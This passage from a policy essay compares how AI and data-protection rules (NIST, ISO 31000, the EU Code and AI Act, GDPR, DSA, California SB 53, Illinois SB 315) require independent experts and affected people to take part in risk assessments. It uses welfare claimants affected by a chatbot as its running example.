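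Compliance audits are useful in their own right. They are easier to repeat than risk assessments, and two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a company published a document or ran a promised test. A regulator can also act on the result. It is much harder to penalise a company because an expert thinks its model is too dangerous, unless the law sets a limit on acceptable danger, which the Illinois law does not. Compliance audits become a problem when a company presents a clean one as evidence that its model is safe.

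### Standards name more people

Voluntary standards call for wider participation. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that organisations consult domain experts, users and "affected communities" when they assess a system. It also recommends that independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system, take part regularly. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, calls for consulting appropriate stakeholders at every step, from planning to review. An organisation that followed ISO 31000 would consult the claimants about the list of harms as well as the finished summaries.

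Neither document is binding by itself, and NIST says organisations should consult these groups only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates a high risk to claimants could therefore decide it has little need to consult them, even though they would have the most reason to complain.

Laws can give such standards some force. In Illinois, developers will have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer whose framework says it follows NIST and consults affected communities would then have to do both, and an auditor could ask for the records. But the framework covers only catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so it would not cover claimants losing rent money, however many were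 affected.

### Are affected people optional?

Binding rules appear to make involving affected people optional, but it is less clear that they require independent experts.

| Rule | Independent outsiders | Affected people | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | Must test the model before release, with two exceptions | One of several possible sources of information | EU AI Office |
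| AI Act, Article 27 (not yet in force) | Optional | Public body must list them and can choose to involve them | National regulator |
| GDPR | Not required | Organisation seeks their views "where appropriate" | Data protection authority |
| Digital Services Act | Must audit compliance every year | Recommended in a recital | Mainly the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Developer must report how far they took part | No required part in the assessment | State attorney general |
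| Illinois SB 315 | Must audit compliance every year from 2028 | No required part in the assessment | State attorney general and emergency agency |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended "as necessary" | Nobody |

Of the rules in the table, only the European Code requires outside experts to test a model for danger, and companies can decline to sign it. The outsiders that Illinois requires are compliance auditors. These laws therefore require very little independent expertise on risk, and outside experts have taken part mostly through voluntary commitments.

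Affected people have less than that. The GDPR comes closest to giving them a right to speak, but the organisation decides when hearing from them is appropriate. In Illinois, members of the public will be able to report a critical safety incident to the state. The authorities must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public.

Kaminski and Malgieri found a similar pattern in a wide range of privacy and AI laws in the United States and the EU, where participation often takes the form of "softer interventions rather than mandates". Draft Californian privacy rules from November 2024, for example, provided that a risk assessment "may" involve consumers or groups that represent them. A Colorado law on facial recognition was firmer and set up a task force that had to include representatives of affected groups. But the task force was a public body that advised on policy,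 and companies did not have to include outsiders in their own assessments.

They trace this softness to two movements that favour participation for different purposes. Community campaigners, many of them concerned with policing and racial justice, want people to be able to refuse a harmful system. Supporters of risk management want companies to learn about problems and reduce them, with regulators setting broad goals and leaving the details to each organisation. Vague duties to consult suit the second group much better. A risk assessment isn't designed to accept a claimant's answer that the office shouldn't use the chatbot at all.

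Another practical reason is that qualified evaluators are much easier to define in law than the people affected by a general-purpose chatbot. The European Code, for example, defines evaluators as qualified if they have a doctorate or three years' relevant work. A general duty to consult affected people would be nearly impossible to enforce, and companies might satisfy it by posting an online form and ignoring the responses.

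Narrower duties would avoid much of this. A law could require a developer to consult people affected by uses for which it already has customers. Or, like the GDPR guidance, it could let companies decide whom to consult if they explain in writing why they left a group out. The Illinois auditors could check that explanation without having to judge how good the consultation was.

Kaminski and Malgieri would go further, with stricter duties, funding and expertise to help groups take part, and a right for affected groups to contest a system once it is in use. At present, a claimant who loses an exemption can usually appeal only against the decision in her own case. If she wins, the office corrects her file but keeps using the chatbot. Under a group right, a welfare charity could combine forty such cases and challenge the summaries themselves. A successful challenge would have to lead to a change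 in the system, so the company would have a strong reason to consult claimants before release, even if no law required it.
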